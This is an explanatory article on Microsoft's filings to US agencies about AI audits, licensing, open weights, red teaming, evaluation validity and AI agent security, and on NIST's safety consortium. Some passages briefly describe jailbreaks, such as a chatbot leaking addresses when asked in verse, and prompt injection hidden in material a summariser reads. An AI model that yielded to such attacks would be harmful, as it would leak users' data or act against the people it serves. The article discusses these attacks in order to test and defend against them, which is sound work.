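# Microsoft's filings to US agencies on AI accountability, open weights and safety institutes

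## What are these filings, and what is the consortium that Microsoft joined?

Since 2023 Microsoft has sent at least four letters to agencies of the US Commerce Department about how companies should audit, test and release artificial intelligence. Two went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. Two went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidance, most of it voluntary. Each letter responded to a public notice in which the agency invited anyone to answer its questions. In February 2024 Microsoft also joined a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups that NIST had set up to work with its new AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models.

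| Date | Agency and docket | Subject | Signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | NTIA, NTIA-2023-0005 | Accountability for AI systems, including audits | Not confirmed |
| 2 February 2024 | NIST, sent by email | NIST's tasks under Executive Order 14110 | Natasha Crampton |
| 27 March 2024 | NTIA, NTIA-2023-0009 | Foundation models with widely available weights | Natasha Crampton |
| March 2026 | NIST, NIST-2025-0035 | Security of AI agents | Not confirmed |

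Crampton is Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. A few terms recur throughout. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that developers can build many applications on. Its weights are the parameters it learned in training, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Red teaming means probing a system in a structured way, as an adversary or an unusual user might, to find harms and gaps in its protections. In an audit, someone other than the team that built a system checks it against stated claims or criteria. An AI agent is a model with software tools that let it act on its own.

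Microsoft also answered notices of this kind before 2023. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) comments on the first draft of NIST's voluntary guide to handling AI risks, and the company referred to that guide repeatedly in its later letters.

### How a request for comment works

The NTIA's 2023 inquiry followed the usual process. On 13 April the agency published a notice in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal. It invited public comments through Regulations.gov until 12 June and promised to use them in drafting a report on AI accountability policy. NTIA (2023) then counted roughly 1,447 written comments and put them online.

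None of this is regulation. When a US agency proposes a binding rule, it must normally take comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency doesn't. An agency that issues a request for comment isn't proposing a rule and doesn't have to reply to anyone. The responses don't bind the people who wrote them either. Microsoft recommended licences for foundation models in June 2023, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA's Call For Accountability*, and it could have opposed them a year later without breaking any promise.

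NIST calls its version a request for information. The one on AI agents, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), appeared on 8 January 2026 and closed on 9 March. NIST numbered its questions and told respondents to say which ones they were answering. It also warned that it would post comments without redaction, so firms should leave out confidential business information. This matters when reading Microsoft's accounts of its own safety work, because a company writing for a public docket leaves out whatever it regards as a trade secret, and the agency doesn't have to verify the rest.

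The agency then decides how to use the responses. NIST staff first summarized those on AI agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, reported wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. The responses are also meant to inform later guidance, which NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* describes as voluntary.

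### What the agencies can do, and why a company answers

The NTIA studies questions and makes recommendations, which have an effect only if the president, Congress or another agency acts on them. It cannot license an AI model, fine its developer or order an audit. NIST has more influence on technical matters but hardly more power over private firms. By law, it can do measurement research, compile data, collect and share scientific information, and help industry improve its products. Some of its security standards bind federal agencies, but private AI developers can choose whether to follow its guidance, and NIST tests their unreleased models only if they agree.

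Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) probably give the best explanation of why Microsoft would take part. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of the 2026 docket for the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, they argue that voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect. A court hearing a negligence case is likely to treat a published NIST standard as the benchmark for reasonable care. Federal purchasing offices may copy the standard into their contracts, and insurers may copy it into their underwriting criteria. A firm that ignores the standard is then at a disadvantage, even though no law requires it to conform.

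Microsoft's letters give this some support. In March 2024 the company asked NIST to write guidance on using other developers' AI models, and asked the White House budget office, which sets rules for federal agencies, to adopt it. Voluntary guidance would then become government practice in the way Wallsten and Oh Lam describe.

A company also benefits if NIST builds on a framework the company already follows, because it then has little to change. Microsoft (2024) told NIST in its February letter that it had committed to implementing the AI Risk Management Framework. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Microsoft was among the many respondents in 2026 who wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than start a new one. Compliance costs fall harder on small firms, but they found only one respondent, a trade association for app developers, that raised this point directly.

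Wallsten and Oh Lam think there is little danger for now of large companies writing their own rules, because the respondents came from many layers of the industry (such as model developers, cloud platforms and sellers of identity software) and no single layer is concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to define the framework. That argument is reasonable for the docket as a whole but less reassuring about Microsoft, which does business in several of those layers. Microsoft also had a simpler motive, compatible with the strategic one, because NIST asked for case studies and concrete examples from people who build these systems, and Microsoft has them.

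### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. It required NIST to write a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI, and to produce guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm. Other sections covered AI-generated content and work on international standards. The order also required the Commerce Department to consult the public on open-weight models and report to the president, and the NTIA took on that job.

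NIST moved quickly. It published its request for information in December 2023, closed it in February 2024 and released drafts for comment in April, according to the timeline in NIST (2024), a presentation on the agency's AI work. Microsoft wrote both of its 2024 letters in response to inquiries that the order prompted.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended its instructions but did not withdraw what NIST had already written under them. The 2026 notice on agents still refers respondents to the generative AI companion and to a guide on secure software development from the same batch of work. It cites NIST's statutes as its legal authority, and these do not depend on any executive order. Microsoft's first letter did not depend on the order either, since Microsoft sent it more than four months before Biden signed the order.

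### The institute and its consortium

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. NIST assigned it to evaluate the capabilities and risks of AI models with other agencies and partner countries. NIST also set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) to get outside help.

NIST's founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), required each applicant to submit a letter of interest naming its intended role, the expertise it would bring and the products, data or other technical capabilities it would use. NIST accepted complete letters first come, first served. The organisations it selected had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside party do research together. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it cannot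 pay the partner. Membership therefore showed that an organisation had something to offer and had signed the contract, not that its conduct was good.

More than 600 letters had arrived by 15 January 2024, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). On 8 February, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that the consortium had over 200 members. The Reuters article *US says leading AI companies join safety consortium to address risks* (Shepardson, 2024) lists Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta among them. Membership later passed 280.

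The founding notice gave the consortium a long list of tasks, from benchmarks for dangerous capabilities to tools for authenticating digital content. According to BABL AI, a member company, the work in practice fell into five fields: synthetic content, risk management for generative AI, evaluation, red teaming, and the safety and security of frontier models, the most advanced ones. At a plenary in December 2024, members presented a template for organisations to report voluntarily how they manage generative AI risks, and research on how to evaluate whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. NIST also listed work on safeguards against deliberate misuse.

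Joining required Microsoft to contribute expertise, or some mix of expertise, models, data, products, computing infrastructure and meeting space, and to work with NIST's staff and the other members under the contract. The founding notice did not oblige members to follow the group's guidance or to let NIST test their models before release. NIST did not promise to use what members proposed.

The consortium gave Microsoft a second way to reach NIST. In its letter of 2 February 2024, six days before Raimondo's announcement, the company said it was keen to support NIST's work through AISIC. By 27 March it was a member, as Microsoft (2024) disclosed in a footnote to its letter to the NTIA. That letter suggested work for the consortium, including guidance on which components of an open model developers should release for which purposes. NIST founded the group to collect such contributions, so this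 is not improper, but it makes influence hard to trace. Where NIST later published something that resembles a request in one of Microsoft's letters, the idea may have come from the letter, the consortium, or any of the other organisations that wanted the same thing.

The public could see less of the consortium than of the letters. NIST promised in 2023 that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", but only members could attend the December 2024 plenary.

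### What became of both after 2024

The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it remains part of NIST. The consortium kept its old name until 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, widened its purpose to include innovation and the adoption of American AI, and invited new members. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the change as part of the Trump administration's wider shift in its approach to AI.

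The consortium kept more of its earlier work than its new name suggests. It now has six task groups. One drafts standards for testing AI systems, another looks for gaps in the science of evaluation, and a third writes templates for documenting models and data. A fourth develops tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, and a fifth works with a US intelligence research agency on the flaws of large language models. The sixth is the old group on chemical and biological security, which NIST says it is "restarting". No group has red teaming or synthetic content in its title. The consortium had evidently been mostly inactive in the meantime, because NIST wrote in its July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs* that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August.

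Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign a contract amendment. It limits what they may say publicly about the consortium to a fixed statement, which includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". A member that wants to publish an outside piece, such as an opinion article, has to send NIST the draft first.

NIST's member list of 20 October 2026 still includes Microsoft, with a separate entry for GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns. The list has 190 entries, down from 280 earlier. NIST gives no reason there for the drop, though the need to sign the amendment may explain part of it.

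A separate agreement between Microsoft and CAISI covers testing of the company's own models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced it on 5 May 2026, along with similar agreements with Google DeepMind and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had made theirs in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and have since renegotiated them. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do, and some of the testing can take place in classified settings. By the time of the May announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations across all developers.

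Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* puts more weight on joint research, especially on making adversarial tests more systematic and easier to reproduce. The company signed a parallel agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute at the same time. It justifies both agreements by arguing that testing for national security risks takes expertise that only governments and their agencies hold. Neither NIST nor Microsoft named a Microsoft model that CAISI had tested or mentioned any power for CAISI to delay a release. NIST wrote of "driving voluntary product improvements".

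## What did Microsoft ask for on audits, licensing and accountability?

Microsoft's June 2023 letter to the NTIA ran to 16 pages. The agency had asked 34 questions about how to hold companies accountable for the risks of AI, and it was especially interested in audits, assessments and certifications. Torres, in *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability*, and Search Engine Journal both summarise Microsoft's answer as six recommendations:

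- Build on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, so that impact assessments and red teaming spread faster, especially for high-risk systems.
- Regulate AI by layer of the technology, with licences for foundation models and for the companies that run the infrastructure.
- Create a public registry of high-risk systems and tell people when AI has generated what they are looking at.
- Give lawmakers and regulators the money, training and coordination to oversee AI.
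- Fund research on realistic evaluation benchmarks, on explaining what models do and on how people interact with them.
- Develop international standards that outside assurance can rest on, much as the ISO 27001 series does for information security.

Of these, only licensing would have let a government stop a company from training or releasing a model. Microsoft asked for much less on audits, and neither account lists a request for compulsory outside audits. The NTIA's report on the inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), cites the letter for the view that an "assurance ecosystem" (the auditors, certifiers and testers who check AI systems from outside) needs investment in international standards.

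It makes sense to put standards first because two auditors with no shared criteria can reach opposite verdicts on the same hiring tool, and a buyer can't tell which to believe. But an international standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, and companies were already releasing AI products. Goodman responds that auditors can start with the narrower job of checking whether a system performs as its developer claims.

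### How the layered scheme would work

Microsoft had explained its licensing idea at more length on 25 May 2023, in *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023). Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, proposed that the law should place each duty on the organisation that controls the relevant part of the technology. His main example was GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. OpenAI's staff developed it on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for them in Iowa. The finished model ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and other companies' software sent it prompts over the internet. Smith divided this arrangement into three layers for regulation: the application people use, the model underneath it, and the data centre that trains or runs the model.

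Smith thought existing law was enough for AI applications in many areas. A US bank may not discriminate by race or gender when it grants mortgages, even if it uses an AI model to choose the applicants. AI also affects people's safety and rights most at the application level, and often people can test for harm only there, since the same model may draft emails in one product and rank job applicants in another. Smith therefore wanted agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration to hire AI specialists and enforce the rules they already had.

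A law against discrimination helps only people who can find out that they have suffered it. Goodman points out that people may not know an AI system was involved in a decision about them, which can keep them from asserting their rights. Microsoft's proposed registry, modeled on Amsterdam's algorithm register, would help a little by giving the public a plain-language overview of each high-risk system and the measures protecting people's rights. A rejected borrower could learn from it that the bank uses AI, but probably not why the bank refused the loan.

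Smith did think new law was needed for AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids and water systems. The government would define which systems the law covered. Developers would have to build in a "safety brake" that could disengage the system if it behaved in unintended ways, and operators would have to test it regularly. These systems could run only in licensed data centres, whose operators would have a separate way to intervene if the safety brake failed.

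Smith proposed that a new agency license the most capable models, endorsing a call that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made to Congress the week before. Regulators might at first identify these models by the computing power used to train them, which is a rough guide to what a model can do, and soon move to a threshold based on capabilities. A developer would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have internal and external experts test it before release. Controls on deployment would depend on the risks identified, and monitoring would continue after deployment.

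This testing by external experts was the closest Microsoft came to proposing compulsory independent evaluation, and it covered only a few models. The company promised that experts independent of the product team would red team its own high-risk products, but those experts could be Microsoft employees.

Data centre operators would need a licence too, and would have to meet requirements on cybersecurity, physical security, safety and perhaps export controls to get one. Smith argued that data centres are a practical place to enforce controls because training an advanced model takes specialised chips and a lot of computing power, while anyone with access to a model's weights can easily move them between countries.

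Operators would also take on a version of banks' "know your customer" duty to verify who their clients are and watch for suspicious activity. Developers of powerful models would have to use licensed data centres. The operators would check who was using a model in certain sensitive cases and might report any computing job large enough to be a major training run, so the regulator could find out whether the developer had a licence.

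Microsoft repeated the proposal twice that year. In July, Microsoft (2023) published a list of voluntary commitments, the same month the White House announced commitments from leading AI developers. The company promised to support a licensing regime, know-your-customer rules and a national registry, and to publish an annual report on how it manages AI. The annual report was the firmer commitment, because supporting a law requires little of a company until someone drafts one.

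On 12 September, Smith (2023) told senators that Microsoft supported a framework from Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. Under the framework, an independent body would run a licensing system that covered AI models and their uses and varied with the risk. This system was apparently broader than Microsoft's own scheme, which left most uses to existing law. Smith thought the framework struck a sensible balance but warned that many important details still had to be settled.

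### What the other developers wanted

In its letter to the NTIA, OpenAI supported registration and licensing for future generations of highly capable models, according to Torres, but left open how third parties should assess them. Google preferred a "hub-and-spoke" system, in which each sector's regulators would oversee AI with guidance from a central agency such as NIST. It also suggested independent risk assessments for companies that deploy high-risk systems. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic asked for mandatory adversarial testing before release, either through a body like NIST or by giving researchers access, and for confidential reports to regulators on large training runs.

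Microsoft seems to have gone furthest of the four on licensing, because it wanted licensing to cover the infrastructure as well as the models. Google and Anthropic were more specific about outside checks.

### Would licences protect large companies?

A licence has fixed costs, such as testers, security staff and lawyers, which a large company can spread over much more revenue than a start-up has. Torres reports that Luis Barrera, who runs a small company called Splyt, asked the NTIA in the same docket to remember small start-ups, because heavy regulation slows them down and penalties hit them hard.

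In a passage that Goodman quotes, the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC similarly objected that complex frameworks relying mainly on auditing tend to "further empower industry leaders" and overburden small businesses. Neither Barrera nor the groups were writing about Microsoft's plan, but the objection applies to it with some force because Microsoft rents out data centres. If every developer of an advanced model had to use a licensed data centre, companies that already owned suitable ones would gain customers.

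Smith anticipated part of this. The licence would cover only a few frontier models, so a company like Barrera's, which uses AI to run its business, would probably never need one. Developers could choose among several licensed data centres or build their own. Operators of critical infrastructure could also qualify for a licence without going through a large cloud provider such as Microsoft.

This is a good answer for start-ups that build on other companies' models. It does much less for a new company that wants to compete with OpenAI, because the right to build a licensed data centre is of little use to a company that can't afford one. If a law set the licensing threshold at a fixed amount of computing power and computing kept getting cheaper, smaller and smaller developers would also need a licence. Smith wanted to replace that threshold soon, but he also wanted Microsoft and other leading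 developers to help governments define the new one.

The three advocacy groups, however, wanted companies to have to prove that their AI products are not harmful. They were not asking for lighter regulation, and they distrusted schemes that let industry do the checking. They thought large companies can benefit from weak rules as well as strict ones. So whether Microsoft's licence would have protected incumbents depends heavily on who would have written the tests and how much it would have cost to pass them.

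### What the NTIA recommended

The NTIA published its report on 27 March 2024, the day that comments closed on its separate inquiry into open-weight models. According to Axios (2024), Alan Davidson, the agency's head, connected the two when he told reporters that trust in AI systems, "whether open or closed", depends on whether people can hold them accountable.

Goodman writes that an NTIA employee read all the comments. About 175 of them came from organisations or people writing on their behalf, and industry accounted for nearly half of those. The agency made eight recommendations, and most correspond in some way to requests Microsoft made in its letter or in Smith's May 2023 paper.

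| NTIA recommendation, March 2024 | Closest Microsoft request, May or June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Write guidelines for audits and auditors | International standards for assurance |
| Improve and standardise what developers disclose | Transparency reports, a registry and labels on AI-generated content |
| Work out how liability rules apply to AI, and add to them if needed | Enforce existing law on applications |
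| Invest in staff, data, computing power and access for evaluators | Train regulators and support a national computing resource for researchers |
| Fund research on testing, access tools and the origin of content | Fund research on evaluation and explainability |
| Require independent evaluation and inspection of high-risk models and systems, as needed | Internal and external testing as a condition of a licence for the most capable models |
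| Build capacity across government, including registries of high-risk deployments, incidents and audits | A new licensing agency and a registry of high-risk systems |
| Require sound AI governance from government contractors and grantees | Have vendors of critical AI systems attest that they follow NIST's framework |

The NTIA went further than Microsoft on independent evaluation. It wanted agencies to require independent evaluations of some systems that posed a high risk to people's rights or safety, in certain cases both before and after release. It judged that risk by the setting in which a system was used, so a hiring tool could need an outside evaluation even if its model were ordinary. Under Microsoft's scheme, the same tool would have been subject to employment law and might have needed an entry in the registry.

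Microsoft and the NTIA also differed on what a registry of high-risk systems should contain. Microsoft wanted the public to see an overview of each system, while the NTIA also wanted records of adverse incidents and audits, which people could use to check a company's description. Their positions on government contracts were closer, except that Microsoft proposed to let vendors vouch for themselves. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a trade union body, had told the NTIA that self-attestation was not enough to protect workers, consumers or the public.

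Microsoft went further than the NTIA on licensing. The NTIA accepted that some models might need certification before release, but it left open whether existing agencies or new bodies should take on the government's cross-sector work. It did not call for licensing data centres in any of its eight recommendations.

Goodman cites Microsoft's letter as an example of proposals for closer scrutiny of highly capable models, and Smith's paper in passages on a new regulator, federal purchasing and the registry. In the sections on access for auditors and researchers, Goodman cites the Alignment Research Center (which tests models for dangerous capabilities), the non-profit OpenMined and researchers at Stanford, but not Microsoft. The citations show that the NTIA considered the company's proposals. They are poor evidence that Microsoft persuaded it to adopt any of them, because the same footnotes often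 cite other commenters who made similar suggestions.

### What became of the licensing proposal

Congress has not enacted the Blumenthal-Hawley framework. The know-your-customer idea got closer to becoming a binding rule when the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers keep track of their foreign customers, partly to deter misuse of AI. Microsoft replied on 29 April 2024, asking the department to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

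This did not contradict Smith, who had proposed checks on customers only in certain cases and had left open who should collect the data. But it is useful evidence of how firm Microsoft's support was, because the company asked for a narrower obligation when a regulator turned one of these ideas into a detailed and costly one.

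## What did Microsoft tell NIST about evaluations and red teaming?

In its letter of 2 February 2024, Microsoft told NIST that there was not yet a widely accepted way to show that the tests used to audit AI systems work. The letter's first 19 numbered recommendations concern measurement and red teaming. The rest concern AI-generated content, including watermarks and records of where an image came from.

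Microsoft treated evaluation and red teaming as separate jobs. Evaluation measures how well a system works, how often a known problem occurs and how much a safeguard reduces it. Red teaming is a search for problems that nobody has thought to measure. A red team might discover, for example, that a chatbot reveals home addresses when the user asks in verse. Evaluators would then send the chatbot thousands of similar requests and count the failures.

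### Why Microsoft distrusted the available tests

A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Microsoft listed several reasons to doubt that benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to score models, are valid. A benchmark's data may be biased, or its answers may have leaked into a model's training data, so that a high score reflects memorization. An update can also change how a model responds to the same prompt.

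*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging AI evaluations, divides validity into narrower types, using International Mathematical Olympiad problems as an example. Construct validity is whether solving these problems captures all the components of reasoning and nothing else. External validity is whether the result holds in other settings, and predictive validity is whether the score forecasts later outcomes. A benchmark can do well on one type and badly on another.

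Microsoft wrote its own tests for each product. For Bing Chat, it measured jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), harmful content and claims that the sources didn't support, and it reran the tests whenever the product or its safeguards changed. It told NIST that it often found tailored tests more useful and more valid than public ones. That is plausible, because a test written for Bing Chat can use the kinds of questions its users ask. But outsiders can't check whether Microsoft's private tests are better if there is no accepted way to prove validity, and Microsoft gave NIST no data comparing the two kinds of test.

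The second problem was that most benchmarks test models, while people use whole systems, which combine a model with instructions, filters, data and an interface. Microsoft gave the example of two summarisers, one for tables of sales and customer data and one for e-mail. Either could mishandle a restricted topic or be attacked through malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, but no test input makes sense for both. If a tester sends the e-mail questions to the sales tool, it will mostly return error messages, which can't be used to judge its safety. A careless scoring program could still rate the tool as safe, because error messages contain no harmful content.

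Testers can therefore reuse a list of risks and some of their software, but they have to write new inputs for each kind of system. This makes scores hard to compare. If the e-mail tool passes 95% of its tests and the sales tool passes 90% of different ones, the e-mail tool is not necessarily safer. Standard benchmarks still help a company choose between models before it builds anything, but they are less useful for more specialised products.

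This is also a problem for rules that set a minimum score. Suppose a regulator required 95% of an AI system's statements to be supported by source documents, which Microsoft calls groundedness. The rule might suit a tool that answers questions about company policy, but it would ban a tool for writing fiction. Microsoft also gave the example of healthcare transcription, where perfect accuracy would be ideal but a system that makes fewer mistakes than people do may already be an improvement.

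These are good arguments against one threshold for all AI systems. They are weaker against a threshold for a single use, since a regulator could require medical transcription software to beat the average human error rate. Microsoft also had an interest in flexible rules because it sells many different AI products. If every system needs its own test, the developer will usually write it, which makes it more important for someone else to check that the test is valid.

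The third problem was that both AI and the science of measuring it keep changing, so any fixed set of tests goes out of date. Microsoft wanted better tests and a regular process for revising them. Testing before release can cover rare cases that users may never try, while later testing can show how people use a product and whether its performance declines. In 2024, though, testing after release was mostly spot checks, and it raised unresolved questions about access to users' data.

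### The four requests

Microsoft asked NIST to take the lead on four things:

1. An ontology, meaning an organised map of the kinds of measurement and how they relate, with definitions of the main terms.
2. Criteria for a good measurement instrument, beginning with validity and reliability (whether it gives consistent results), and guidance on common mistakes.
3. Practical guidance on building instruments and keeping them up to date.
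4. A catalogue of the capabilities and risks that the government most wants to measure, the projects working on them, and the instruments that meet NIST's criteria.

The second request included working with other countries' AI safety institutes and towards an international standard. Microsoft thought NIST should focus on general methods for judging validity rather than checking existing benchmarks one at a time, which takes a lot of work and helps only with those benchmarks.

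The catalogue would probably have had the most practical effect. If NIST listed a test as fit for federal agencies to use, their purchasing offices could ask every vendor for results on that test. Microsoft suggested that the catalogue track the AI safety working group of MLCommons, an industry body that develops benchmarks, and disclosed in a footnote that it belonged to the group. The company could have helped write tests that NIST later approved. That conflict of interest is manageable if NIST applies its criteria strictly, but it is a good reason for NIST to publish the evidence behind each approval.

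### What red teaming can show, and what it costs

Microsoft told NIST that a red team relies on its skill at thinking of interactions that might get past a system's protections, so it doesn't need the large amounts of data that systematic measurement requires. This makes red teaming especially useful for new systems, which may have no usage data or existing tests, and for severe risks such as help with making weapons.

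A red team covers a limited part of a system at one point in time. If it finds three ways to extract private data, the developer still doesn't know how often users would come across them or how many others the team missed. A team that finds nothing hasn't proved the system safe. Microsoft recommended systematic measurement for known risks, monitoring to catch attacks on live products, and specialist reviews for matters such as medical privacy.

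Microsoft opposed treating red teaming "as a panacea or as a universal requirement". It also argued that the exercises are slow and expensive and that few people have the necessary skills. It wrote that a typical exercise led by outside experts cost between $25,000 and $75,000 in early 2024.

A company with 200 AI systems would pay between $5 million (200 × $25,000) and $15 million (200 × $75,000) to run one exercise on each, and would have to pay again after major updates. If it used risk criteria to pick the 20 most dangerous systems, one round would cost between $500,000 and $1.5 million. Microsoft asked NIST to publish examples of such criteria.

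Microsoft could easily afford $15 million, so the shortage of skilled people is its better argument. The price matters more to a small firm, which might spend $75,000 testing a product that earns little more than that. Costs may have fallen since 2024. Microsoft expected developers to build successful attacks into automated tools, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the companion guide for generative AI, notes that AI-led red teaming can be more cost-effective than using people alone.

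Microsoft thought an organisation might reasonably skip its own red teaming when it builds a low-risk system on a frontier model that has already been red teamed extensively. But that could be a mistake, because a system's problems can come from the data and tools connected to the model, as Microsoft's summariser example shows. The organisation would also decide for itself whether its system is low-risk, and it would save money by skipping the test.

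### How independent is an internal red team?

When Microsoft wrote about independent red teaming for its own high-risk systems, it usually meant that the red team and the product team reported to different executives. It borrowed the idea from banking, where the Federal Reserve's guidance is that people other than a financial model's developers should check it.

A separate reporting line helps, because a product manager with a launch date to meet can't tell the red team to soften its findings or reassign it. But both executives answer to the same chief executive, and the company decides what to publish. The comparison with banks is also incomplete, because government examiners can inspect how a bank checks its models, while Microsoft's red team had no comparable supervisor in 2024.

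IAPS (2024), a think tank that answered the same NIST request, argued that outside evaluators and auditors can give people who don't work in the industry the more reliable information they need to make public decisions about AI. It also wanted NIST to set minimum standards for auditors' resources.

The kind of independence a tester needs depends on who has to trust the result. An internal team that knows the product well suits a developer that wants to find and fix faults quickly. A regulator or a customer has reason to want a tester whom the developer doesn't employ. Outside testers are also under pressure if the developer pays them and they hope for another contract, so publishing their methods and findings would help too.

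Microsoft wanted the amount of outside review to depend on the risk, and didn't think the review always had to include red teaming. The following month, the NTIA went further and called for mandatory independent evaluation of some high-risk systems. NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute also moved towards a stricter idea of independence. Its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second draft of voluntary guidelines, recommends that developers choosing a red team consider its independence from the developer, not just from the product team, and whether it has conflicting incentives. These are only factors to consider, so a developer could still follow the guidelines with an internal team. The draft also recommends giving the red team at least as much information as an attacker would have.

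### Testing for weapons and child abuse material

Some tests need knowledge or legal permission that companies lack. To find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a developer needs both skilled red teamers and experts on such weapons, and much of what those experts know is secret. Microsoft told NIST that hardly anyone has both kinds of expertise and the necessary security clearance. It wanted the government to help the two groups work together, with lead agencies coordinating the work so that companies didn't have to approach each specialised agency separately.

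A tester who gets a model to produce child sexual abuse material may be breaking the law. Microsoft asked policymakers to consider a safe harbour, a limited legal protection for companies that generate the inputs and outputs needed for this testing. It also asked them to consider a similar protection for training software to detect the material, because the usual method recognises only images that someone has already identified. Specialised organisations with legal permission and support for their staff might have to do some of the testing.

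A safe harbour for testers could also protect someone who only claims to be testing, so its value would depend on who qualifies and how they store or destroy the material. Microsoft proposed working out the protections with child safety organisations but didn't draft the conditions.

NIST could do more about weapons risks than about red teams' exposure to criminal law. Under the testing agreement Microsoft signed in May 2026, government evaluators can work in classified settings and give feedback through a task force of national security experts from several agencies. NIST described its centre, CAISI, as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. This is close to the arrangement Microsoft had asked for. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested in its 2025 draft that developers consider waiving their terms of service and legal liability for red teams. Such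 a waiver would protect testers from a lawsuit by the developer but not from prosecution, because only legislators can create an exemption from criminal law.

### What NIST later published about testing

NIST agreed with much of Microsoft's assessment in its July 2024 guide for generative AI. It warned that results from laboratory tests and benchmarks may not carry over to real use, and that passing a professional exam written for people doesn't establish that a model is competent in the profession. It also recommended field tests with users. NIST defined AI red teaming, as Microsoft had asked, and described several types, including exercises by experts and by the general public.

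Progress on proving validity has been slower. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge". The agency released draft guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and acknowledged that such tests can't meet every goal of evaluation. The following month it published statistical methods for estimating the uncertainty in benchmark scores and demonstrated them on 22 models and three benchmarks. These methods help more with reliability than with validity, because they can show a buyer how precise a score is but not whether the benchmark tests the right skill.

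NIST has also taken up Microsoft's point that different systems need different tests. In 2025 it outlined a standard to help people design tests for particular systems, which it planned to submit to a private-sector standards committee. In August 2026 it released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts the framework with "one-size-fits-all tests". But if organisations build their own assessments, their results may again be impossible to compare.

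Another new NIST programme deals with leaked test answers. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that developers can have their models tested on data they haven't seen. The programme began with image analysis, so it doesn't yet cover most of the products Microsoft wrote about.

Microsoft asked for help with building evaluations, interpreting their results and red teaming a system's safeguards. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published shared practices for automated evaluations in July 2026, but they don't cover any of these.

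None of these publications is the catalogue of approved instruments that Microsoft requested. Not publishing one is probably sensible while the criteria for approval are unsettled, because a federal buyer could easily mistake NIST's listing of a weak test for proof that a product is safe.

### The March 2026 filing on AI agents

Microsoft returned to testing and security in March 2026, when it answered NIST's January questions about securing AI agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam's review of the docket, the source here for Microsoft's positions, lists the company as answering all five groups of questions: threats, security practices, assessment, control of the environment where agents run, and wider policy and research.

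Microsoft reportedly asked NIST mainly for extensions to its existing frameworks and new definitions of a security incident. The extensions would add material on AI agents to the AI Risk Management Framework, the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's catalogue of security controls and its guide to secure software development. For instance, an existing rule that employees should have access only to the files they need could become a rule about which files an agent may open and which software it may run.

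But many respondents also told NIST that agents differ fundamentally from ordinary software. They act unpredictably, remember earlier work and take many steps on someone else's authority. An extension written too quickly could miss the risks this combination creates.

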